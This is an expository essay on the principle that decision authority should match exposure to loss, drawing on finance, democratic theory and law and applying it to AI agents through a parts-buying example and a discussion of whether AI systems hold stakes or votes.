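# Matching Decision Authority to Risk Exposure in AI Systems

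## What the principle says

Under the principle of matching decision authority to risk exposure, a party should have more power over a decision the more it stands to lose if the decision turns out badly. Versions of the principle apply to builders, shareholders and voters, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI systems.

The principle is relevant to AI because companies now let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation, known as the principal) buy goods and run other software with little supervision. A human buyer who chooses badly can lose money, a job or a good reputation. It is much less clear what a program can lose, since its operator can copy it or restore an earlier version. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which analyses AI agents through the law and economics of delegation, raises the same doubt about enforcement, noting that nobody has yet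 shown how a fine or social disapproval would work on an AI agent that has acted unsafely.

### Three claims under one name

People use the principle to express at least three different claims, and an arrangement can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

The most familiar claim is that whoever decides must be exposed to the result. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should be "exposed to some damage". In their examples, a cook should test his own food, and helicopter repairers should be ready to take random flights on the machines they maintain. Under this claim, someone who already holds authority but has too little to lose must either take on more exposure or give up the authority.

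Another claim is that people exposed to the results of a decision should have a say in it, whether or not they currently do. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose this as a rule for democracy: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They use "stakes" to mean how much a person's interests differ between the available options, and they count human flourishing in general, not only money. Raising the decision-maker's own risk does not meet this demand. A factory owner who lives beside his own chimney has plenty to lose from the smoke, but his neighbours still have no say in it.

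The remaining claim is that no one should hold authority to cause more loss than they can make good. Its concern is whether the victims get repaired. Hammurabi's code, which is about 3,800 years old, put a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner, and Taleb and Sandis call this the best risk-management rule ever. That builder was certainly exposed. But his death compensated nobody, so the rule in its literal form meets the demand for exposure and fails the demand for repair. (Taleb and Sandis add that the law need not be literal, since a court can convert the penalty into money.)

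Support for this last claim is thinner than for the other two. The nearest working precedent comes from tax. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, publishes guidelines on how companies in the same multinational group should price their dealings with each other, which includes determining which company carries a given risk. A contract alone does not settle this. As Kluwer Tax Blog (2018) summarises the guidelines, a company assumes a risk only if it controls that risk and has the financial capacity to bear the consequences. HMRC's *Transfer pricing operational guidance*, which sets out how the UK tax authority reads the rules, explains that the analysis reallocates the risk if either element is missing. A company that took on the risk by contract, but has neither the control nor the money, may be entitled only to a risk-free return. This test supports pairing control with the means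 to pay, but it reallocates risk and leaves authority unchanged, so it does not support limiting what anyone may decide.

The claims can conflict, as a faulty boiler in a block of flats shows. A tenant with no savings could die if it explodes, so she should have a say in how it is fixed. But she could never pay for the damage to the building, so the demand for repair counts against letting her direct the work alone. Her landlord lives abroad and has generous insurance. He can make good almost any loss, but he would personally lose very little, so the demand for exposure counts against letting him decide.

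### The basic terms

Decision authority is the power to decide what is done, whether formally granted or held only in practice. A director who signs every appointment has formal authority, but if she always takes the first name on her assistant's shortlist, the assistant is doing much of the choosing. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction between formal and real authority in 1997. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies it to software: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep final approval. An organisation chart therefore doesn't reliably show how much authority an AI system has.

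Exposure means the losses a party would itself suffer if a decision turned out badly. A cook who eats the food he serves is exposed because, if it is spoiled, he will fall ill along with his guests. Losses need not be physical or immediate. Taleb and Sandis count damage to reputation when it lowers future earnings, as it does for a surgeon whose patients can see his malpractice. Exposure is narrower than stakes, which also include what a person could gain. Someone who would get to work an hour faster on a new bus route has a stake in whether the council approves it, even if a refusal would leave her no worse off than she is now.

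To bear consequences, an entity must have something to lose and must persist so that the loss can fall on it. A travelling salesman who has no savings and takes a new name in every town meets neither condition. The tax test above covers only the financial condition, because a company in a corporate group already has a registered identity that persists from year to year. Software may not persist in this way. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, focus mostly on persistence and ask whether a penalty changes anything in the system that did the harm.

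Exposure and capacity are easily confused. A contract can make a penniless subcontractor liable for a million-dollar loss, which leaves him heavily exposed on paper, but he can lose only what he has.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or remedy it in some other way. For example, a plumber whose bad joint floods the flat below must replace the neighbour's ceiling or pay for a new one.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A head teacher answers to a board of governors, which can ask why exam results fell and can dismiss her. Hu and Rong, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, split accountability into answerability (someone can identify and examine the actor) and enforceability (the consequences actually constrain what the actor does next). *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a survey of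 definitions of accountability, describes an account by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg that ties it closely to authority. One party gives another some power to decide, and in return can demand a justification and, if necessary, impose a sanction, which may mean taking the power back. Being accountable is separate from owing compensation. The governors can dismiss the head teacher without her owing anyone money, and a plumber who damages a ceiling may have to pay for it without justifying himself to a board.

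### What "proportional" could mean

Writers who want authority to be "in proportion" to exposure may mean any of three rules: a strict ratio, a ceiling, or a minimum exposure for any authority at all. To see how these differ, suppose a contractor would personally lose $10,000 if a job went wrong, and could pay out a total of $50,000, including his insurance. For simplicity, we can measure his authority by the largest loss his decisions could cause.

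- Under a strict ratio, authority is a fixed multiple of exposure. If the multiple is two, he gets authority to cause a loss of $20,000. Someone with twice his exposure gets twice as much.
- Under a ceiling, authority may be anything up to what he can make good. He can take on any job that could cause up to $50,000 of damage, and the rule is indifferent to where he stands below that line.
- Under a minimum, he needs only enough exposure to qualify. If the minimum is $5,000, he passes, and the rule then puts no limit on the size of the job.

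The standard example of a strict ratio is the company share that carries one vote. A shareholder with 30% of such shares casts 30% of the votes and bears 30% of any loss on the shares. In 2002 a group of company law experts advising the European Commission argued that risk-bearing capital should carry control rights "in proportion to the risk carried", since its holders bear the final effects of what they decide. The Commission later considered acting on this idea. Its *Impact Assessment on the Proportionality between Capital and Control in Listed Companies* (2007) reported that 44% of the 464 European companies in one study had at least one device for separating votes from capital, such as shares with multiple votes. Commission staff accepted that a shareholder whose votes far exceed their capital has an incentive to extract value at the expense of the rest, but found too little evidence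 of how often this happens to recommend a ban. The strict ratio was too contentious to impose even for shares, where exposure is about as easy to measure as it ever gets.

Strict proportionality also raises a mathematical problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. Any two of the larger voters have four of the seven votes and win, while the small voter and one larger voter have only three and lose. The small voter therefore can never change the result, despite holding a seventh of the votes. Anyone who wants power in strict proportion to stakes must first choose what to count as power, and this choice matters a great deal for small groups. Brighouse and Fleurbaey ask only for a positive relation between power and stakes, and say that "an exact proportionality" is not essential.

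Taleb and Sandis require only exposure to "some damage", enough to deter a person from taking careless risks, and they accept that this may not be sufficient to make anyone safe. For example, when the helicopter repairer takes his random flight, he risks only his own life, whether the aircraft normally carries two passengers or twelve. The rule gives him a strong reason to tighten the bolts, but it doesn't limit how many passengers one repairer should be responsible for.

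They also come close to a ceiling when they say that, where nobody can enforce exposure, the system should change so that errors have smaller consequences. This advice matters especially for AI systems because it can still be followed even if a program turns out to have nothing to lose. The claim that no one should be able to cause more loss than they can make good is explicitly a ceiling. The other two claims leave more choice, though a minimum fits the demand for exposure most naturally and a loose ratio fits the demand for a say.

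### Where the idea comes from

The principle has no single founding text. Taleb and Sandis trace the demand that decision-makers be exposed to risk back to Hammurabi and to the Lex Rhodia, an ancient sea law under which all parties to a transaction shared the losses. The demand for a say comes from democratic theory, where a number of writers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have some part in it. Company law contributed the link between capital and votes. The field of law and economics contributed the problem of the "judgment-proof" party, who has too few assets to pay for the harm they can cause. Researchers studying AI agents have taken up these ideas only recently, and mostly one at a time.

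The closest statement for AI agents comes from Hu and Rong, who read Taleb and Sandis as requiring "symmetry between decision authority and exposure to downside". They add that this symmetry must be backed by "absorbing states", or irreversible outcomes, as when bankruptcy permanently removes a bad forecaster from the business. Their reading is somewhat stronger than its source. Taleb and Sandis write at length about moral symmetry, but their rule requires only some exposure, while "symmetry" suggests that exposure should match authority. Hu and Rong mention the idea in a single sentence of a paper about whether punishment can work on AI agents at all, and they do not turn it into a formula for how much authority an agent should have.

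Their practical proposal does contain a kind of proportion. They argue that, for now, high-stakes AI agents should stay tied to a human principal who can really control them and shut them down, and that the principal's liability should match his actual control, whatever his formal authority. This adjusts exposure to match authority, whereas a limit on what the agent may do would adjust the authority instead.

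### An example: the parts-buying agent

To test this, suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to place 1,000 orders for parts a month. The agent occasionally orders a wrong part, which can injure someone outside the company. A safety check costs $3,000 a month and reduces the monthly chance of such an injury, across all orders, from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The injury would cost $2,000,000.

| | Monthly cost of the check | Chance of an injury each month | Loss to outsiders if it happens |
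|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | $3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Without the check | $0 | 3 in 1,000 | $2,000,000 |

The manufacturer is the agent's principal. The outsiders have no contract with the manufacturer and no say in choosing the parts or deciding on the check. In almost every month nothing goes wrong, with or without the check, so a run of quiet months is very weak evidence of whether anyone is paying for the check.

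## Why a decision-maker should be exposed to the outcome

Taleb and Sandis give two reasons why decision-makers should share the losses they might cause. The first is that someone who would suffer in a disaster has a reason to prevent it and little to gain from hiding the danger. The second is that people who keep taking bad risks eventually lose so much that they have to stop.

One argument for exposing decision-makers to the outcome is that it gives them a reason to avoid faults that outsiders can't see. A builder knows more about a house than its buyer or any inspector does. The foundation is the best place for him to cut corners, because nobody looks there and the house may stand for years anyway. An inspector can only look for faults, but a builder who would share the harm from a collapse has a reason not to create them.

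Driving shows how exposure to the outcome can remove people who misjudge risk. A bad driver risks his own life along with everyone else's, so sooner or later he crashes and stops endangering other people, even if he believes he drives superbly. Exposure quickly deters people who knowingly hide risks, but it removes those who honestly misjudge them only in the long run, as their losses mount.

### How hiding a rare loss pays

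Taleb and Sandis support the incentive argument with a model of an operator, such as a fund manager, who receives a share of the gains and pays nothing towards the losses. He keeps his job until the first bad period and then loses it. In the simplest version, his expected pay is roughly

share of gains × average gain in a good period × F / (1 − F)

where F is the chance that any one period is good. The last term is the number of good periods he can expect before the first bad one. The size of the loss appears nowhere in the formula. The operator can therefore raise his pay by making bad periods rarer, even if he also makes them so severe that his principal ends up worse off.

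Suppose an operator chooses between two strategies over 100 periods. Strategy A earns 1 in every period. Strategy B earns 2 in 99 periods and loses 150 in the remaining one. The operator receives 10% of the gains.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's result before paying the operator | 100 | 48 |
| Operator's pay with no share of losses | 10 | 19.8 |
| Operator's pay if he also bears 10% of losses | 10 | 4.8 |

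If the operator bears none of the losses, he nearly doubles his pay by choosing B, which halves his principal's result. If he bears 10% of them, B costs him 15 in the bad period and he prefers A. Any share above about 6.5% makes A the better choice for him, but only if he can pay it. If he has only 5, he still does better with B, whatever share his contract sets.

The threat of dismissal exposes an operator to the outcome, but it does little to deter one who plans to leave soon. Suppose that B instead carries a 1% chance of the big loss in every period, and that the operator loses his job when that loss occurs. Over 100 periods he can now expect about 12.6 from B, which is less than before but still more than the 10 he would get from A. A pays him better only if he hopes to stay for about 158 periods or longer.

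The principal will also struggle to see the problem in the results. If the loss is equally likely to occur in any of the 100 periods, there is an even chance that it hasn't occurred by the halfway point. In that case, B has earned 100 by then and A only 50. A principal who judges by past performance would give the operator of B a bonus and probably more money to manage.

In a second version of their model, Taleb and Sandis let the amount under the operator's control grow for as long as he avoids a loss. When 90% of periods are good, growth of about 35% a period raises the multiplier on his pay from about 5 to about 446. When only 60% are good, the same growth raises it from 1.5 to about 11. The operator gains far more from making losses rare when avoiding them brings in more money to manage. Their example is IndyMac, an American lender that failed during the subprime mortgage crisis after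 its risks had kept growing while no losses appeared.

Removal works slowly when losses are rare. If many operators use B and each faces a 1% chance of disaster per period, half of them are still in business after about 69 periods. By the time an operator is removed, his principal has already lost 150, so removal mainly protects the people who would have hired him next.

### Evidence from bankers and lenders

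The model shows that unexposed operators have a motive to take hidden risks, but it can't show how often real people act on it. The most direct test here is *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), which studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws had limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Broadly, if one of these bankers failed, his creditors could not take the property his wife had brought to the marriage. Bankers who had married earlier could still lose their wives' property.

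Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more heavily relative to their own capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to recognise losses. When the Long Depression began in 1873, these banks lost more capital and deposits. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Bankers who married later were probably also younger, and young men may take more risks regardless of the law, but age alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The study supports the incentive mechanism in particular, because the bankers behaved differently before the depression had driven anyone out.

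In securitisation, a firm called the sponsor pools loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. If the sponsor sells all of these claims, it has little reason to care whether the borrowers repay. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required American sponsors to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with some exemptions.

Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, used those exemptions to estimate the rule's effect on commercial mortgages. He compared changes in covered and exempt loans over the same period, so that anything affecting the whole market would largely cancel out. Covered loans fell by about 3.6 percentage points as a share of property value, and the properties earned more income relative to the debt payments. Fewer of the loans ran into trouble, even after he allowed for their visible characteristics.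 But borrowers paid for this safety through interest rates that were about 0.47 percentage points higher, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

A second study, *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities*, similarly found that under the risk retention rule, loans became less likely to default and sponsors less likely to shop around for a flattering credit rating. The rule also slowed the growth of credit, so some of the improvement probably came from lending less.

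In *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019) collected retention data on 206 commercial mortgage deals from 2017 and 2018. Wherever they could find the figures in the deal documents, the issuer had chosen to retain only the legal minimum of 5%.

The form of the exposure matters as much as its size. A sponsor can keep 5% of every security in the deal, or it can keep the piece that absorbs the first losses until that piece is used up. Suppose a $100 million pool loses $3 million. The holder of a $5 million first-loss piece bears all of it, while the holder of a 5% slice bears $150,000. If the pool loses $20 million, the first-loss holder loses $5 million and the proportional holder loses $1 million. First-loss exposure therefore gives the holder a strong reason to avoid ordinary losses, but the holder's loss stops growing once the pool has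 lost $5 million. This limit matters for rare catastrophes, where the operator in the model needs more to lose.

The rule also lets issuers of commercial mortgage securities sell the first-loss piece to an outside buyer, who must hold it for at least five years. Flynn and colleagues found that, in practice, issuers who choose the first-loss form always sell it. Some of the authority moves to the buyer along with the risk. The buyer can have doubtful loans removed from the pool before the deal closes, and can later appoint the company that deals with troubled loans. The issuer still bears the cost of losses that the buyer expects, because they lower the price of the piece, but not of losses that neither of them foresaw.

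### When exposure failed to restrain risk

Exposure can improve one decision while making another worse. *Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk* (Cheng, 2023) examined American banks that package home loans, which became subject to the 5% retention rule in December 2015. The share of their loans in arrears fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points, but their overall portfolios became riskier. The ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets, which counts riskier assets more heavily, rose by 2 percentage points.

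In Cheng's explanation, banks gamble because others bear part of the loss. A bank's shareholders have limited liability, so they keep the winnings from a successful gamble while the bank's lenders absorb much of the damage from a failed one. A bank that must keep more of a loan has more reason to monitor it. In his model, though, monitoring improves the odds of a risky project more than those of a safe one, and holding more assets is costly. Past a certain level of retention, the bank therefore monitors its loans well but prefers to gamble. Cheng concludes that 5% retention is too high, but this depends on his model, in which monitoring and gambling increase together only when retention is above its best level. Even without the model, the measured rise in portfolio risk is troubling because it suggests that a bank can take its extra risks wherever other people still bear the losses.

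A much larger stake does not remove the problem. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) examines 198 deals, worth $143 billion in total, that pooled short-term loans on commercial property such as apartment blocks awaiting renovation. Sponsors in this market kept an average of about 17.9% of each deal, more than three times the legal minimum, and held the part that takes losses first.

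To protect the other investors, these deals use cash that would have gone to the sponsor's piece to repay the senior investors if too many loans go bad. This gives the sponsor a strong reason to stop loans from being recorded as bad. It can delay a new appraisal of the building, change the terms of the loan, or buy the loan out of the pool at face value and hold it on its own books. Compared with independent sponsors, those that also controlled the companies servicing the loans changed the terms of more loans and bought more out, and their pools showed fewer defaults.

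When a sponsor pays full price for a bad loan, it bears the loss itself, which is more or less what exposure is supposed to achieve. Investors had also earned good returns up to that point, so it would be too strong to say that these sponsors cheated them. But this protection depends on the sponsor having enough money, so in a severe downturn many unrecorded losses could surface together. The operator in the Taleb and Sandis model hides risk because he has nothing to lose, whereas these sponsors had a reason to delay bad news because they had a great deal to lose.

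Exposure also fails when people are wrong about the risk. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge research by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives, who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. Furfine mentions a similar objection to the 5% rule from the economist Paul Willen, who argued that financial firms made the 2008 crisis worse partly because they held too much property risk of their own. If so, a rule making them hold more was misguided.

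Taleb and Sandis still call exposure necessary, replying that a chief executive who misunderstands risk is at least more likely to ruin himself. This falls back on the argument that exposure removes people who misjudge risk. That argument is reasonable where failures are small and frequent, as on the road, but much weaker for a large bank. Its first serious failure may also be a crisis for everyone else, and a government may rescue the bank before it can leave the market.

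### Organisations that separate decisions from risk

Many organisations work without exposing their decision-makers to much of the outcome, which suggests that exposure is not strictly necessary. The managers of a large company usually own only a small part of it, and a charity has no owners to bear losses. In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Fama (1980) treated managing and bearing risk as two naturally separate jobs. Investors who spread their money over fifty companies can bear the risk without knowing how to run any of them, and the managers need not be rich.

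Specialisation explains why people would want to separate making decisions from bearing the risk, but not what stops managers from abusing their position. To explain this, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided each decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. They argued that organisations that separate decisions from risk survive because their contracts give approval and checking to different people from those who propose and carry out the decisions. In a hospital run by a charity, for example, the chief executive might propose a new wing and oversee its construction, while the board approves the plan and reviews the spending. Fama and Jensen found the same division in large companies, professional partnerships, nonprofits and financial mutuals, which their customers own.

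An operator who had to explain strategy B to an independent board before using it would probably never get permission, even if he stood to lose nothing. This is a serious challenge to the claim that exposure to the outcome is necessary.

The board has to understand what it is approving, however, and the two sides disagree about how well it can. Taleb and Sandis assume that the person hiding a risk knows far more than the person looking for it, while Fama and Jensen's answer depends on somebody else being able to judge the decision well enough to block it. A board that sees only the results of B's first 50 periods has an even chance of seeing a perfect record, and it may conclude that the operator is doing well. Separation works best where outsiders can inspect the decision itself, as they can with an architect's plans for a hospital wing, and exposure matters more where they have to wait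 for the outcome.

The board members also need a reason to do their job. If they risk nothing either, the same problem exists one level up. They may care about their reputations or the hospital, but then the arrangement depends on choosing people who care about these things.

Evidence from commercial property deals suggests that exposure works better when the decision-maker is separate from whoever checks the decisions. An independent servicer can refuse to treat a change to a troubled loan as routine. When the sponsor owns the servicer, the servicer is no longer an independent check, and Broxterman and colleagues found that sponsors changed and bought out the most loans in these deals. Sponsors had substantial exposure in every type of deal, but only some of them also controlled the servicer that was supposed to check them.

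### Judges and trustees

Some offices require the decision-maker to have no stake in the outcome. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a lawsuit against it. A trustee managing an orphan's inheritance should not buy the orphan's house for himself at a bargain price. We trust these decisions more when the person making them has nothing to gain or lose from the choice.

Defenders of exposure can reply that judges and trustees still have something to lose. A court can remove a dishonest trustee and order him to repay the money, and a corrupt judge may face disgrace, which Taleb and Sandis would count as exposure. On this view, judges and trustees give up only the exposure that would bias their decisions, such as a judge's shares in the defendant, and can still be punished for abusing their office.

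The reply works fairly well for trustees but less well for judges, because many legal systems deliberately protect judges from the consequences of unpopular or mistaken rulings. Suppose a judge makes an honest error and an innocent man spends ten years in prison. A higher court may overturn the ruling and embarrass her, but she keeps her salary and her post, so she loses far less than he does. If embarrassment counts as exposure, almost everyone is exposed. Taleb and Sandis cannot easily accept such a loose standard, because they complain about officials whose harmful decisions come to light too late for anyone to trace the blame.

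A better explanation is that the judge has no share in the gains. The operator in the example chose B because he received 10% of the profits. If he earned a flat salary, A and B would pay him the same and he would have no financial reason to hide a loss. Removing his share of the profits can therefore remove the temptation just as effectively as making him share the losses. But it gives him no reason to search hard for the better strategy, which is why courts also rely on written reasons, appeals and careful appointments.

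Exposure to the outcome is one remedy when a person can profit by pushing hidden losses onto others and nobody else can judge the decision in time. The evidence from New England and from the 5% rule gives good reason to want it in such cases. If an organisation can remove the profit or check the decision in advance, a decision-maker with little to lose may do perfectly well.

### Which mechanism could work on an AI system

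Exposure to loss works as an incentive only if the decision-maker can anticipate the loss, connect it with the choice being made, and choose differently as a result. Whether any AI system can do this is a separate question, and a contract that makes an AI agent "liable" does not show that the agent can.

A bad decision-maker can be removed even if it does not fear the outcome. A bad driver leaves the road whether or not he was afraid of crashing, and a company can withdraw a harmful program that has no concern for its own survival. To do this, the company must notice the harm, trace it to the right system, stop using every copy, and avoid replacing the system with a new version that has the same fault.

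A crash on the road physically stops the driver, but when the parts-buying agent orders a faulty part, somebody else is injured and the agent keeps placing orders until someone decides to switch it off. If the manufacturer saves $3,000 a month by skipping the safety check and pays nothing for injuries to outsiders, it has little reason to switch the agent off. Removal can work even if the AI system has no incentive, but only if the people who run it have one or an outside authority has the power to step in.

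Rare harms also make it hard to know which systems to withdraw. Without the check, a single manufacturer would wait about 28 years on average for the first injury. Choosing agents by their early results could favour the dangerous version, because it looks cheaper in nearly every month.

Using many copies of one agent makes its faults easier to detect. If 1,000 manufacturers use the same agent and report every injury to a shared register, they would expect about 36 injuries a year without the check and about 12 with it. That difference is large enough to notice within a year, and the manufacturers could then withdraw or correct all 1,000 copies together. No one could learn so quickly from one builder or one banker. But a fault would also reach every manufacturer before anyone noticed it, and about 24 more people would be injured during that year.

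## Why the people exposed should share in the decision

If the manufacturer in the parts-buying example had to pay for injuries, it would have a reason to run the safety check, but the outsiders at risk would still depend on its choice. The demand for a say means that they should share in that choice.

Political theorists call the general idea the all-affected principle. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, define it as the view that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if the decision affects her interests. This settles who takes part, but not how much power each person gets. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a rule that settles both: power should be proportional to stakes, so people with no stake get no formal power. Under this rule, one person, one vote is right only where stakes are about equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey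 think is roughly true of a national election.

### Respect, autonomy and better outcomes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend their rule with arguments from equal respect, autonomy and the quality of decisions.

The usual defence of equal votes is that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. One reply is that equal votes achieve this only when stakes are similar. Suppose a whole country votes on whether to close one village's only bridge. Each villager has the same vote as a stranger 300 miles away who will never cross it, so the strangers can easily outvote the village. This system shows everyone equal but limited respect, because every other village is just as helpless when the vote is about its own bridge.

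Autonomy here means control over one's own life. If a choice concerns only one person, such as what she believes, she should make it alone. On this view, basic rights are the extreme case of proportional power, because one person holds the whole stake. For choices that concern several people, Angell and Huseby describe a case in which weighted votes give everyone more control. For example, suppose three neighbours each want to build a shed, which would be worth 5 to its owner and mean a loss of 1 in sunlight for each of the others. With equal votes, the other two outvote the owner 2–1 on every shed. If votes are weighted by stakes, the owner wins 5–2 each time, and each neighbour ends up 3 better off.

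### The weighted-majority theorem

The argument from outcomes rests on a theorem about weighted votes. Suppose three households share a courtyard. Moving the bins would save two of them a short walk, a benefit of 1 each, but would put the smell under the third household's window, a harm of 5.

| | Effect of moving the bins | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | +1 | 1 for | 1 for |
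| Household 2 | +1 | 1 for | 1 for |
| Household 3 | −5 | 1 against | 5 against |
| Result | −3 in total | Passes 2–1 | Fails 5–2 |

If the votes count equally, the bins are moved and the households end up 3 worse off in total, whereas with weighted votes the bins stay where they are and the total is 0.

The same thing happens whatever the numbers. Each person's weight is the size of the difference that the decision makes to her. Everyone who would gain votes in favour, so the votes in favour add up to the total gains, and the votes against add up to the total losses. In other words:

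votes for − votes against = total gains − total losses

The proposal therefore passes exactly when it does more good than harm.

The full theorem also allows extra priority for people who are badly off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey adjust each person's level of interests with a concave function, such as the square root, which rises more slowly the better off she already is. Suppose a proposal would raise a well-off person from 100 to 121 and reduce a poor person from 9 to 1. Without the adjustment, the gain of 21 outweighs the loss of 8. With the square root, the well-off person moves from 10 to 11 and the poor person from 3 to 1, so the poor person wins by 2 votes to 1.

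Weighted voting also avoids the cycles that can arise under ordinary majority rule, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under the theorem, each option has a single total, so ranking the options by their totals can't produce a cycle.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that someone can compare one person's gain with another's loss on a common scale, and that they set new weights for every pair of options. For example, a council might choose between an incinerator, a park and a playground for an empty site. A woman next door has a lot at stake between the incinerator and the park, but hardly anything between the park and the playground. A single average weight would give her too little power over the first choice and too much over the second.

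Everyone must also vote for what is in their interest. Suppose the third household would gain 5 from moving the bins but wrongly believes that it would lose. Equal votes still pass the proposal 2–1, but weighted votes reject it 5–2, and the households miss out on a total gain of 7. Weighting gives the most power to the people with the most at stake, so their mistakes also do the most harm.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is still useful when an official knows the stakes this precisely, because she can know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person would prefer. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI governance, discusses a data centre that brings jobs and tax revenue, and one of its interviewees recalled people's fear of higher energy costs. A planner could tell that the nearest residents have a lot at stake, but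 not how they would vote.

### What follows for AI systems

If an AI system has no interests, no decision can go well or badly for it, so it has no stake and a vote weighted by stake counts for zero. Suppose the households gave a vote to a robot that collects the courtyard's bins. With equal votes, the robot could turn the 2–1 result into a tie, but with weighted votes, the proposal fails 5–2 however the robot votes.

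The robot could still advise the households or carry out their decisions. One household might let an AI agent vote in its place, but the agent would then be using that household's share of the power. The conclusion is only that a system without interests has no claim of its own to decide, however good its judgement.

An AI system with interests would have some claim to share in decisions that affect it. Changing what a system does isn't enough to give it that claim, since a cold night changes what a thermostat does without making anything worse for the thermostat. *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore considers two further conditions. One is "patiency", the kind of standing that makes an entity's interests count, and the other is the capacity for political judgement or action. Whether any current system has interests is a separate, empirical question.

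Even an AI system with interests might not get to cast its own vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that trustees should use the voting share of anyone who cannot represent their own interests, such as young children. By the same reasoning, an AI system that had interests but poor judgement would get a trustee. And if every copy of a system counted as a separate voter, a company could outvote a town by starting more copies.

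For now, the strongest claims to a share in the decision belong to people, often people outside the developer and the company using the system. In the parts-buying example, the check costs $3,000 a month and prevents a $2,000,000 injury in 2 months out of every 1,000, so it is worth an average of $4,000 a month to the outsiders. If each dollar at stake carried one vote, the outsiders would win by 4,000 to 3,000 and the check would stay. If the check prevented half as many injuries, they would lose by 2,000 to 3,000, so votes in proportion to stakes would not give them a veto.

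Making the manufacturer pay for every injury could lead to the same two results, but the manufacturer would still make both decisions alone. Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes would move some of the authority to the outsiders.

However, the outsiders would struggle to use it. If 100,000 people share the risk, each has about 4 cents a month at stake, and hardly anyone would attend a meeting over that amount. They would need representatives, and somebody would have to decide how many votes each representative gets. *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations* (2022) reports that the best weights are proportional to each group's size under its assumptions about people's preferences, but to the square root of that size under other assumptions. A town of 40,000 people would get four times as many votes as a town of 10,000 under the first rule and twice as many under the second.

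### People who bear AI risks without power over them

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) offer a way to identify who lacks a say. For each risk an AI system creates, they ask who makes the decisions, who benefits and who is exposed. They take their list of possible relationships between these roles from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk | Example |
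|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | Developer | Surgeon and patient | Surgeon and patient | An AI system designs a surgical tool for one patient |
| Guarantor | Microsoft | Users of its AI tools | Microsoft | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if what they make infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | Developer | Developer | Worker who 3D-prints the tool | The system produces a flawed design |
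| Adjudicatory | Regulator | One group | Another group | A regulator decides whether to allow an AI system |

In every row, somebody depends on the decision-maker. Such dependence isn't necessarily bad; airline passengers depend on the pilot, for example. Douglas and colleagues call it domination when the decision-maker can impose a risk at will and no effective rule limits that power.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) starts from trials of self-driving taxis in Chandler, Arizona. One nearly hit a resident's 10-year-old son, and his mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The car did the boy no physical harm, but Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company still wronged the family by holding unchecked power over their safety. They compare the family's position to that of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes.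 The slave still isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time. A low accident rate would therefore not fully answer the mother's complaint.

Douglas and colleagues conclude that a robotaxi developer dominates other road users but not its own passengers. Passengers choose to get in, and the developer is accountable to them. A cyclist on the same street can do little except campaign for a ban, and only traffic laws restrict what the developer may do to her.

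How free the passengers are depends on their alternatives. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) points out that whoever has least at stake in a bargain often has the most power, because they can most easily walk away. An employer with 50 applicants can lose any one of them, while an applicant with no savings badly needs the job. Similarly, a passenger with three other ways to get home can refuse a robotaxi, but someone whose town has no buses may have to accept whatever risk the developer has chosen. Better alternatives, such as restored bus service, would give people more power without giving them a vote.

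Douglas and colleagues think that laws, duties and accountability can stop dependence from turning into domination. They assume that AI systems are not moral agents, so these duties fall on people. Their view does not require giving people power in proportion to their risk, since a strict safety law with a working complaints process might protect the cyclist without letting her decide anything.

AI systems already influence who gets a loan or a university place. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should be able to deliberate on how these systems use data, what objectives they pursue and how people obtain redress. Legal protection may be enough where people broadly agree on what counts as safe, but it is a weaker substitute for a say in the decision where they disagree about the trade-off, such as whether faster deliveries are worth more traffic outside a school.

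### How far the principle should reach

Critics object that the all-affected principle gives a say to too many people. Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman choosing whom to marry. Her choice may greatly affect a man who loves her, but he plainly shouldn't get a vote on it. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* replies that some interests are protected, so people may pursue them without anyone else's permission. This answers the marriage example, but it means that stakes alone do not settle who decides, because someone first has to determine which choices are protected.

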